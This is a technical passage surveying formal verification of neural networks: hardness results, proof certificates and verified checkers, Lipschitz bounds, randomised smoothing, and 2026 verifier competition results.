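4. The sum of all the distances is at least those three distances, so m is at least 1.

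The property "m is at least 1/2" thus holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast and complete verifier for ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. So would a fast program that only estimated the minimum of m to within 0.4, so the hardness doesn't come from distinguishing nearly equal numbers.

Attacks and relaxations both do badly on these networks. For ReLU(2p − 1), the triangle's upper line is exactly p, so the relaxation allows t(p) to be 0 for every p. Setting all the variables to 1/2 then gives a relaxed m of 0, so the lower bound is the same for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. An attack can fail even on the formula consisting only of "p or q or not r". Suppose it starts at p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and r = 0.7. The clause unit is 0.4 and the distances add up to 0.6, so m = 1. A small change to any variable changes the clause unit and the sum of the distances by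 opposite amounts, so the gradient is zero, even though the formula is easy to satisfy, for instance by setting p to 1.

### Short certificates for every true property

NP-completeness says that the search for a counterexample is hard. A certificate comes after the search, so we might still hope that every true property has a short one, however long it takes to find. There is a four-step argument against this:

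1. The problem "does a counterexample exist?" is NP-complete.
2. Suppose some format gives every true property a certificate of polynomial length, with a checker that runs in polynomial time and never accepts a false property. Then "does the property hold?" is in NP, because the certificate is short evidence for "yes".
3. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short evidence. Reversing the answers of any problem in coNP gives a problem in NP, which translates into "does a counterexample exist?" by step 1. The original problem therefore translates into "does the property hold?", so by step 2 it is in NP.
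4. Every problem in coNP is then also in NP. Reversing all the answers shows the converse, so NP = coNP.

Isac and colleagues draw the same conclusion, that producing polynomial-size proofs for every true property would prove NP = coNP. Whether NP equals coNP is a major open problem, and most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. If they differ, every certificate format with a fast and sound checker leaves some true properties without short certificates.

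The argument is about the length of certificates, so it holds even if the verifier has unlimited time or hardware. It covers proof trees, semidefinite certificates and any format invented later. But it doesn't show which properties lack short certificates or how common they are, and it depends on an unproved assumption.

### A simple property with an enormous proof tree

For a particular kind of certificate, we can prove that some trees must be large without assuming anything about NP. The following example adapts a standard one from integer programming. Take an odd number v of inputs between 0 and 1, and let

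m = |x1 + … + xv − v/2| + t(x1) + … + t(xv)

where t is the distance function above, and two ReLUs compute the absolute value. The minimum of m is 1/2. If we round every input, the sum becomes a whole number, which differs from v/2 by at least 1/2, and rounding changes the sum by no more than the total of the distances.

Now suppose that a verifier tries to prove that m is above 1/4 by splitting on ReLUs, and keeps the original triangle for each ReLU it hasn't split. For an input it hasn't split on, the triangle allows t to be 0 at any value. For an input it has split on, t is 0 only at one end, which is 1 in the active case and 0 in the inactive case. As long as fewer than half of the inputs are tied to 1 and fewer than half to 0, the others can bring the sum to exactly v/2. The relaxation then contains a point with m = 0, and the verifier has to keep splitting. (Splitting on the two ReLUs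 in the absolute value doesn't help, because their inputs are zero at this point.)

Every finished leaf therefore lies below at least (v + 1)/2 splits, so the tree has at least 2^((v+1)/2) leaves. With 101 inputs and 204 hidden units, that is 2^51 leaves, or more than two quadrillion.

The rounding argument proves the same property in two sentences, so the property has a short proof, but not one that uses only case splits and triangle relaxations. SAT competition entrants had a similar problem with reasoning about whether sums are odd or even, which was easy to do but hard to record in a proof log. The bound of 2^51 doesn't apply to verifiers that also use lemmas, learned clauses or joint constraints, though each of those methods may have bad cases of its own. The rules a checker accepts therefore determine which true properties have short certificates.

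### What worst-case hardness leaves open

The networks in these proofs have weights chosen to make verification hard. Trained networks might be much easier, and developers are free to choose networks that they can verify.

Verification can be much faster in practice than in the worst case, as the collision-avoidance benchmark shows. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

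Training networks to be easier to verify also helps, but it leaves some cases unresolved. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods of this kind, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Overall, 5% of the runs timed out. On CIFAR-10 photographs with changes of up to 2/255, 6.6% of runs timed out for a standard network and 14.3% for a wider version of it.

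Because of those timeouts, we don't know which of the two networks is more robust, even though both were trained to make robustness easy to verify. The verifier proved that the standard network was correct and robust on 66.0% of images, and the wider one on 60.3%. If every timed-out image were robust, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%. With changes of up to 8/255, only 1.3% of the runs timed out, but the proven share was much lower, at about 35% for both networks.

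Difficulty can even vary between two networks that compute the same function. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable ReLUs. To see how this is possible, take a ReLU whose input z always lies between 1 and 3. It is stable and simply returns z. But

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

is also true for every z, and both of these ReLUs are unstable. A verifier that relaxes them separately gets a looser bound on exactly the same function. Part of the difficulty is therefore in how the network is written, and a developer can sometimes remove it without changing the network's behaviour.

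### How far verifiers reach in 2026

The regular track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances from 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94%), proving that the property holds in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It settled every instance in 13 of the benchmarks. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

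The results show how much harder it is to prove a property than to break one. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs a gradient attack and then α-CROWN, with no case splits. On the 16 benchmarks where it settled anything, it found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,087, but only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,607. (One benchmark of small text classifiers supplied 662 of the counterexamples. Without it, SuperSimple still found 81% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, and 32% as many proofs.)

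The SAT ReLU benchmark shows the same thing with known answers. It has 100 formulas with at most 100 variables each, half of them satisfiable. Four tools solved them all. Two others, NNV and n2v, found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 true properties. The perfect scores don't contradict the theory, since ordinary SAT solvers also easily solve random formulas of this size.

Counterexamples are sometimes hard to find, though. In the competition's version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found 45 hidden counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39, and SuperSimple found none.

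The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples found by α,β-CROWN | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
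| CORA | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN decided all 18 properties of the largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, and were deliberately made shallow and narrow to keep them manageable, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their instances undecided. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear step than ReLU networks do.

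The overall figure of 94% also depends on which instances were chosen, and a different selection from the same networks could give a much higher or lower one. For the vision transformers, the designers removed every image on which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample and every image that a simple linear-bound method could easily verify, leaving only those that neither method could easily settle. Kaulen chose his 60 instances to cover a range of difficulty, including some that had already timed out at 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, the most of any tool.

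The best tool on each benchmark settled at least half of the instances. But on the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most or all of their weights to −1 and 1, the tools only found counterexamples and never proved a property. The nine instances that α,β-CROWN left open may be true properties that current methods cannot prove, or false ones whose counterexamples nobody has found.

On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, or some of its answers may be wrong. It received ten penalties on other benchmarks. No rival produced a counterexample here, but the filtering had already removed properties whose counterexamples were easy to find. A certificate for each of the other 77 properties would let others check ACT's answers. The competition doesn't require certificates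 yet, but Ladner and colleagues name proofs of UNSAT results as a longer-term goal.

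## Checkers verified in a proof assistant

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. It is much simpler than the verifier, but it can still have bugs. A bug in a checker is worse than one in a verifier, because the checker should reject the certificate if the verifier makes a mistake, but no later step catches a certificate that the checker wrongly accepts.

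Such a bug can be as small as using the wrong limit for a variable. Suppose a checker testing a Farkas vector sets each variable with a negative coefficient to its upper limit, when it should use the lower one. For the false claim that the small network's y is at most 1.5, a counterexample has y between 1.5 and 4, and the leaf with the row h1 + h2 − y and h1 inactive should give 0 + 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The faulty checker computes 0 + 2 − 4 = −2 and accepts the leaf. It also accepts the other two leaves of the earlier tree, and therefore the whole false proof. Testing the checker on valid certificates would never expose the bug, because the mistake can only make the computed value smaller.

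A proof that the checker is sound rules out bugs like this one. The earlier arguments for Farkas vectors and proof trees are such proofs, but they are about rules described in English, and the program people run may differ from the description. In a mechanised proof, the rule is itself a program, and the theorem is that whenever this program accepts, the property holds.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a verified checker for Marabou's proof trees. Imandra is an industrial proof assistant for programs in a subset of OCaml, so the same code can be both run and reasoned about, and it supports exact arithmetic. The proof took several years. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) presented a working checker but proved only some facts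 of linear algebra about it. The 2024 version by Desmartin and colleagues added a proof for the test at the leaves, and the 2025 version covers the whole tree. TorchLean uses Lean for similar purposes, and the next section covers a robustness certifier verified in Dafny.

### The tree as a data type

The checker takes a query and a tree. The query consists of the matrix A of equations, the lists l and u of lower and upper limits, and a list C of the network's ReLUs. The definition of a tree is short:

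- A tree is either a leaf, which holds a list of multipliers, or a node, which holds a split and two smaller trees.
- A split is either a ReLU split, which holds the positions of the variables z, h and a, or a split on a single variable, which holds its position and a number k.

A single-variable split divides the problem into the cases "at most k" and "at least k". For the small network, the three-leaf tree for "y is at most 2.5" becomes

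```
Node (ReLU (z1, h1, a1),
      Leaf (0, 0, 1, 0, 0),
      Node (ReLU (z2, h2, a2),
            Leaf (0, 0, 1, 0, 0),
            Leaf (1, 1, 1, -1, -1)))
```

This format rules out some errors. Every node has exactly two subtrees, so a tree cannot leave out a branch. The format also doesn't store the limits that apply in each branch, so a certificate cannot contain wrong ones. The 2025 checker computes them from the parent's limits. In the 2024 version, each branch stored its own limits, and the checker tested whether they matched the split.

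The format allows a split on three variables that don't belong to the same ReLU, so the checker looks up every ReLU split in C. If a tree paired z1 with h2, its branches would be "z1 is at most 0 and h2 is 0" and "z1 is at least 0". Neither branch contains the input x1 = 0, x2 = −0.5, where z1 = −0.5 and h2 = 0.5, so the proof would not rule out a counterexample there.

### The soundness proof

At a leaf, the checker completes the vector as PICID does, by adding multiples of the limits to the combined row. For the last leaf of the small network, this gives

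(2·x1 + a1 + a2 − y) + 2·(1 − x1) + (0 − a1) + (0 − a2) + (y − 2.5) = −0.5

The leaf passes if every variable in the sum cancels and the constant left over is negative. Two lemmas in Imandra show that a passing leaf has no solution. One shows that the sum is negative for all values of the variables, and the other shows that it is at least zero at any solution, because the equations contribute zero and the limits contribute zero or more. The proof, including supporting lemmas, is nearly 200 lines long and needs only the easy half of the Farkas lemma.

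Desmartin and colleagues found it harder to prove that the inequalities in this sum are the same constraints as the lists l and u. One part of the program finds a limit by its position in the list, and another works through the list from the front. A human reader sees at once that the two agree, but they had to prove it in Imandra.

At a ReLU split, the checker sets z ≤ 0 and h = 0 in the inactive branch, and z ≥ 0 and a = 0 in the active one, as in the earlier tree. The covering lemma is that any point satisfying the parent's limits, with h = ReLU(z) and h − z − a = 0, also satisfies the limits of at least one branch. If z is negative, h is 0. Otherwise h equals z, so a is 0. The other variables keep the parent's limits in both branches.

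The paper's printed version of this lemma gives z an upper limit of 0 in the active branch too. This makes the lemma false, because z = 1, h = 1 and a = 0 fit neither branch. It appears to be a misprint, since the code and the proof below the lemma both have the correct limit. The error doesn't affect the checker, because the mechanised theorem is about the code.

The full theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree for a query, no assignment of values to the variables satisfies the query. In symbols, for every A, u, l, C and every tree T,

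check(A, u, l, C, T) = true ⟹ there is no s with A·s = 0, l ≤ s ≤ u, and s_h = max(s_z, 0) for every ReLU in C

provided that the lists and the matrix have matching sizes. The proof turns the earlier argument for proof trees into an induction on the tree. The two lemmas above deal with the leaves. At a node, neither branch has a solution by the induction hypothesis, so by the covering lemma the parent has none either.

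The theorem applies to any tree, including one that a buggy verifier or an attacker produced. But a program that rejected every tree would also satisfy the theorem, so only experiments can show that the checker is useful.

### What exact checking costs

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two networks. One predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and the other controls a robot. They chose these benchmarks for their many true properties that Marabou can prove quickly. Marabou produced 293 proofs for the first network and 213 for the second, and the evaluation used those smaller than 5 MB. Both Marabou's native checker and the Imandra checker accepted all of them.

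| | Collision avoidance | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Verification, average | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Native checking, average | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checking, average | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The size limit removed 17 proofs from the first benchmark and 33 from the second. More seriously, Desmartin and colleagues switched off the lemmas that Marabou normally derives from the shape of a ReLU. The Imandra checker can test such lemmas, but nobody has yet proved that part of it sound. Marabou can work without them on small problems, but Desmartin and colleagues consider them essential for larger ones.

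Lemmas also take a long time to check. In the 2023 experiments on five proofs about the ACAS Xu networks, the list-based version of the checker took about five times as long when it tested the lemmas as when it assumed them. One proof took 878 seconds with the lemmas tested and 167 with them assumed. The effect of lemmas on the 2025 figures is hard to predict, because a proof with lemmas may need fewer splits.

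Desmartin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the slowness. The first is exact arithmetic. Multiplying 0.123 by 0.457 gives 0.056211, which has twice as many decimal places, and an exact program must keep them all. A floating-point processor rounds the result to a fixed length in a single operation. Gokavarapu accordingly expresses the amount of computation needed to check a certificate in terms of the length of its fractions as well as the number of non-zero entries in A.

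The second reason is that the checker stores vectors as lists. To reach the hundredth entry of a list, a program has to step through the 99 before it. A list also stores every zero, and most of a large network's matrix is zeros. Lists are convenient for proofs, because Imandra already has verified functions for them and induction follows their structure. In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues tried sparse vectors, which store only the non-zero entries in a search tree. These were faster than lists on all five proofs when the checker skipped the lemmas, but slower on all five when it tested them. The proof that took 878 seconds with lists took 4,785 with sparse vectors.

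It isn't clear how much of the slowdown each cause explains. The native checker took ten times as long on the robotics proofs as on the collision-avoidance proofs, while Imandra's average times were almost the same. If Imandra only performed the same operations more slowly, its times should differ by a similar factor. Desmartin and colleagues suggest that Imandra's checking time may be proportional to Marabou's verification time, but they say this needs further study. The two benchmarks can't settle the question because their verification times are nearly equal.

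These results complicate the claim that checking takes less work than searching. The native checker took about 0.06% of the verification time on one benchmark and 0.5% on the other. The verified checker gives users more confidence in the answer, but it took more than four and a half times as long as verification. Checking still plausibly requires less reasoning than searching, since the checker doesn't choose splits or solve linear programs. The verified checker was slow because exact arithmetic and lists made each operation take far longer.

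### Binarised networks

Binarised networks avoid fractions. Every neuron has the value 0 or 1, every weight is −1 or 1, and a neuron is on exactly when its weighted sum plus a constant is at least zero. For example, x4 might be on exactly when x1 − x2 + x3 is at least 1. This holds exactly when at least two of "x1", "not x2" and "x3" are true, so a SAT solver can reason about the network.

The usual method translates each neuron into clauses, which can produce millions of variables and clauses for a network with only a few hundred neurons. Yang, Tan and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), instead kept each neuron as a single constraint. They extended the solver CryptoMiniSat to reason with these constraints directly and added corresponding proof steps to its proof format.

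The new step derives a clause from one neuron and facts already proved. For example, if the solver has already proved that x4 is off, then at most one of the three statements above is true, so it can add the clause "not x1 or not x3". The checker verifies this locally by assuming the opposite, that x1 and x3 are both on. Two of the statements are then true, so x4 must be on, which contradicts the proved fact. The rest of the proof is a log of clauses like the ones described earlier, with additional steps for odd and even sums.

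A separate program fills in details missing from the log before the final checker reads it. This program doesn't need to be correct, because the checker tests its output. Yang and colleagues used CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, to prove the checker sound down to the machine code that the processor runs.

The tests covered 125 true robustness properties of binarised networks. Robustness here means that the output stays the same when at most a fixed number of input bits change. The alternatives were CaDiCaL, which used clauses, and RoundingSat, which used inequalities over true-or-false variables.

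| Solver | Solved | Solved and checked |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat with neuron constraints | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat solved nearly all the problems, but its checker, VeriPB, finished only 67 of the proofs within the time limit, even though Yang and colleagues ran the unverified version of VeriPB.

The new system averaged 16 seconds for solving and 60 seconds for solving and checking, with each timeout counted as twice the time limit. The checker finished all but one of the proofs, and even allowing for that timeout, checking took longer than solving. Exact fractions are therefore not the only reason this can happen.

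Running benchmarks through the proof checker also exposed a bug in the solver. When the solver assumed that a neuron was off, it reversed the conditions on the neuron's inputs but failed to update its record of which values to watch. It then drew false conclusions. Yang and colleagues report that the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

### Certified counts of counterexamples

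Yang and colleagues also certify estimates of how many counterexamples a network has. They argue that some inputs near a correctly classified one will usually be misclassified, so the number of such inputs can be more informative than whether any exist. This number is well defined because a binarised network has finitely many inputs, but there can be far too many counterexamples to count one by one.

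The counting program, ApproxMC, adds random constraints, each of which fixes whether the sum of a randomly chosen set of variables is odd or even. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining counterexamples. Once few enough remain, the program lists them all and doubles the count once for each constraint. If 30 counterexamples remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 30 × 2^10, or 30,720. With the settings Yang and colleagues used, the estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

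The certificate records the number of random constraints and the counterexamples that remained. The checker confirms that each counterexample is real, has the solver prove that there are no others, and passes that proof to the verified checker. A theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle establishes the 80% guarantee for the whole procedure.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for a proof tree. An accepted count shows that the program carried out the procedure correctly, but the estimate can still be wrong if the random choices were unlucky. The guarantee also depends on the choices being properly random, which the certificate can't show.

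The system produced and checked counts for 827 of 960 problems, with a time limit of 5,000 seconds for each tool. An earlier certified counter that translated the neurons into clauses produced estimates for 663 problems, but only 41 could be checked. The translation added so many variables that most of the certificates took too much computation to check.

### What each design still trusts

The two systems leave different parts unproved.

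| Component | Imandra checker | Checker for binarised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier or solver | Not trusted | Not trusted |
| Program that reads the problem | Trusted | Trusted where the machine-code proof does not cover it |
| Translation of the network and property | Trusted, including limits on hidden units | Trusted |
| Compiler | Trusted | Covered by CakeML's proof |
| Proof assistant | Imandra | The proof system behind CakeML, and Isabelle for counts |
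| Source of randomness | Not used | Trusted for counts |

The Imandra checker's code can run inside Imandra or, as in the 2023 experiments, as OCaml code compiled to machine code by a standard compiler. The compiler and Zarith, the library that performs the exact arithmetic, can both introduce errors that the theorem doesn't cover. With CakeML, users don't have to trust the compiler, but they still have to trust the processor and the proof assistant that checked the proof.

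Misreading the certificate is much less dangerous than misreading the query. The Imandra theorem holds for every tree, so if the program misreads a tree, the checker either rejects the misread tree or accepts it as a different valid proof of the same statement. But if the program misreads the query, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The same danger arises when a program translates the network into a query. Marabou's queries contain limits on the hidden units as well as on the inputs, and the theorem only rules out solutions within those limits. Suppose a faulty translation gave both h1 and h2 in the small network an upper limit of 0.7. For the false claim that y is at most 1.5, the row h1 + h2 − y would be at most 0.7 + 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.1. The faulty query would then have no solution, so the verified checker would correctly accept a tree with a single leaf, even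 though y can reach 2 in the real network.

A checker could prevent this for ordinary interval limits by recomputing them from the inputs with the rules described earlier. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their theorem from the list of constraints to the network itself, and then to properties written in Vehicle, a language for specifying what a network should do. Even the extended theorem would assume exact arithmetic, whereas most deployed networks round. *Spec2Weights* (2026) uses a separate theorem to carry exact certificates over to networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic.

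## Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing

A proof tree for the robustness of one image doesn't help with the next, so the verifier has to start again for every input. A Lipschitz certificate moves most of the computation into a single calculation on the network. After that, anyone can certify an input by running the network on it once and comparing the scores.

### The margin test

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

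|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

The exact constant is the smallest such L, and any larger number is also a valid bound. Here ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, whereas earlier sections limited the change to each pixel separately. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

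Suppose the network gives class c the highest score at x, and L_i is a Lipschitz bound for the difference f_c − f_i. Moving the input by at most r lowers this difference by at most r·L_i. So if

f_c(x) − f_i(x) > r·L_i for every other class i

then c still has the highest score at every input within r of x. The smallest of the ratios (f_c(x) − f_i(x))/L_i is the certified radius at x, and the class stays the same at every smaller distance. Multiplying all the scores by ten would multiply the bounds by ten too, so a large margin alone is no sign of robustness.

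### Multiplying the layers

The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. This norm is also the layer's Lipschitz constant, because the biases cancel when we subtract one output from another. A ReLU never moves two values further apart. The product of the weight matrices' norms is therefore a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

In the small network, the hidden layer turns a change (d1, d2) in the inputs into (d1 + d2, d1 − d2). The squared length of the result is 2·(d1² + d2²), so the layer's norm is √2. The output layer adds two numbers, and its norm is also √2. The product of the two norms is 2, and this bound is exact here because y rises from 1 to 2 between (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), a distance of 0.5.

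At the centre of the input square y is 0, and no allowed input is more than √2 from the centre. The Lipschitz constant is 2, so y is at most 2√2, about 2.83. This is better than the 3 we got from the triangles, but it still doesn't prove that y is at most 2.5. The bound is loose even though the constant is exact, because the same constant applies in every direction. y rises at rate 2 only along the x1 axis, and the corners, which are the inputs farthest from the centre, lie on the diagonals.

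Running the network at more points gives a tighter bound. If we divide the square into four equal squares, y is 1 at two of their centres and 0 at the other two. Every point is within √2/2 of its nearest centre, so y is at most 1 + √2, about 2.41. So four runs of the network and one Lipschitz bound are enough to prove that y is at most 2.5. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a search over such a grid that finds lower and upper bounds on an input's maximal safe radius, the distance to the nearest input with a different class. But a full grid is practical only for networks with few inputs. Halving every side of the input box for a 784-pixel image would give 2^784 pieces.

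A checker can verify a product of norms one matrix at a time. To test whether a matrix W has norm at most s, it can confirm that s²·I − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue, where I is the identity matrix. This is the same check used for a semidefinite certificate.

### Why the product is usually loose

The product is exact for the small network because both layers stretch a change along x1 as much as possible. In a deep network, successive layers usually stretch different directions the most. For example, if one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, each has norm 10 and the product is 100, but together they leave both inputs unchanged. A stack of ten such pairs has a true constant of 1 but a product of 10^20, which would make every certified radius 10^20 times too small.

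ReLUs add to the problem. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has Lipschitz constant 1, but its two layers each have norm √2, so their product is 2. The product allows for both ReLUs being active at once, which never happens.

The exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. For a ReLU network with one output, it is the largest gradient norm over all regions with a fixed activation pattern, and the number of regions can grow exponentially. We could certify larger radii with a local constant, which covers only the inputs near one image, but Cohen and colleagues describe computing it as intractable for general networks too.

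Bounding several layers together can give a tighter Lipschitz bound than multiplying the bounds of individual layers. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports that its method, which uses matrix inequalities, tightened a bound on CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58.

### Training for a small constant

A tighter Lipschitz bound doesn't help if the network's output really does change sharply with small changes to its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows this with one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on the photograph, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

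Training can reduce both the steepness and the looseness. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Its norm is 1 and it treats every direction alike, so multiplying the norms of orthogonal layers loses nothing. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train such layers:

- The training program adds a penalty for matrices that are not orthogonal. This brings them close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee a norm of 1.
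- It computes each matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula whose result always has norm at most 1.
- It starts with orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal.

Developers also replace ReLU with functions that preserve length, such as sorting the values within small groups or taking the absolute value of some of them.

Training must also encourage large margins, because a network with Lipschitz constant 1 and nearly equal scores has tiny certified radii. If the score vector has constant 1, the difference between two scores has constant at most √2. A common training loss therefore penalises any example whose correct class leads by less than √2 times the target radius.

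In principle, this restriction might reduce accuracy only slightly. Some of these designs can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as we like, although Brau and colleagues say this is known only for networks with a single output. In practice, the loss is large. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a network with two billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they trained it for robustness at a distance of 0.14, it classified 57.0% of test images correctly. When they trained the same design for a distance of 1, it classified only 41.0% correctly.

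The method also limits which layers a network can use. Attention, the central operation in transformers, multiplies parts of its input together, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Researchers have designed replacements with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A certifier verified in Dafny

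A bug or rounding error in the training program could leave a layer with a norm above 1, so it is safer to compute the bound from the finished weights. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a program that does this, written in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks programs against their specifications.

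The program first computes a bound for each pair of classes, once per network. It multiplies the norms of all the layers except the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last layer. Then it applies the margin test to each output, using only the scores, the stored bounds and the distance, so the test's running time doesn't depend on the size of the network. The test took about 8 milliseconds per output, including reading the data and printing the result.

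The norms need care, because a norm that is too small makes the certified radius too large. The usual algorithm, the power method, approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early gives an unsound bound. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above:

1. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never less than its norm.
2. The norm of WᵀW is the square of the norm of W.
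3. The program therefore replaces W with WᵀW several times, applies step 1 to the result, and takes one square root for each replacement.

The bounds for the small network's hidden layer are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48 after zero, one, two and three replacements, respectively. The true norm is about 1.41.

Dafny checked that if the program certifies an output at distance r, then any input that produces this output keeps its class within r. The proof covers the code for the norms, the square roots and the margin test. It assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, including the first two steps above. The program calculates with exact fractions. During Gram iteration it shortens them to 16 decimal places to keep them manageable, and allows for the resulting error.

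Tobler and colleagues tried it on three fully connected ReLU networks with 8 to 12 hidden layers and no added constants:

| Test images | Distance | Accuracy | Certified | Correct and certified | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

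The MNIST result leaves little room for improvement. Attacks found counterexamples for enough of the uncertified images that at most 1.72% of the test set could be robust without a certificate. On CIFAR-10, the main weakness was the network, which misclassified more than 40% of the images. About 10% of the images were certified for the wrong class, because the margin test proves only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

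Exact arithmetic is slow here too, but the 19-hour computation only has to run once for each network. It might take less time if an untrusted program supplied the norms and a verified checker applied the eigenvalue test.

Tobler and colleagues also found serious errors in an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, whose design they had adapted. It computed norms with the power method and added a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero, which made the norms too small for layers with small weights. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This barely affects the true constants, but the certifier reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. Attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 images that the certifier had called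 robust, out of 10,000 in the test set.

Another error made the certifier accept an input as robust at every distance if its output scores were all equal. Such an input lies on the boundary between classes, so it isn't robust at all.

### Randomised smoothing

Lipschitz certificates work well only for networks trained with them in mind. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because it creates smoothness by adding noise. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f outputs most often when we add noise to the input. We draw the noise for each input number independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

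Suppose that on noisy copies of x, f returns the top class with probability at least pA and each other class with probability at most pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns the top class for every input closer to x than

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If we know only pA, we can take pB = 1 − pA, and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

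The proof looks for the base classifier that a given shift of the input would hurt most. With two classes, this is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. After a shift of length d, it still returns the top class with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. In the example, this probability is 0.91 at d = 0.5 and falls to 1/2 at d = 1.16. Every other base classifier does at least as well, so the result holds whatever the size or structure of f.

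Smoothing is closely related to Lipschitz certificates. Brau and colleagues explain that applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, for any f. The radius R then follows from the margin test.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may still have a counterexample very close to x, so deploying f without the noise provides no guarantee.

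We can't calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run f on 100 noisy copies to pick the likely top class, then on 100,000 more to find a lower limit for pA with 99.9% confidence. In the example, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies got the top class, using the lower limit instead of 0.99 would reduce the certified radius by less than 0.02.

The number of samples also caps the radius, since even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that pA is 1. With σ = 0.5, unanimous votes from 100, 1,000 and 100,000 copies certify radii of about 0.75, 1.2 and 1.9. In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

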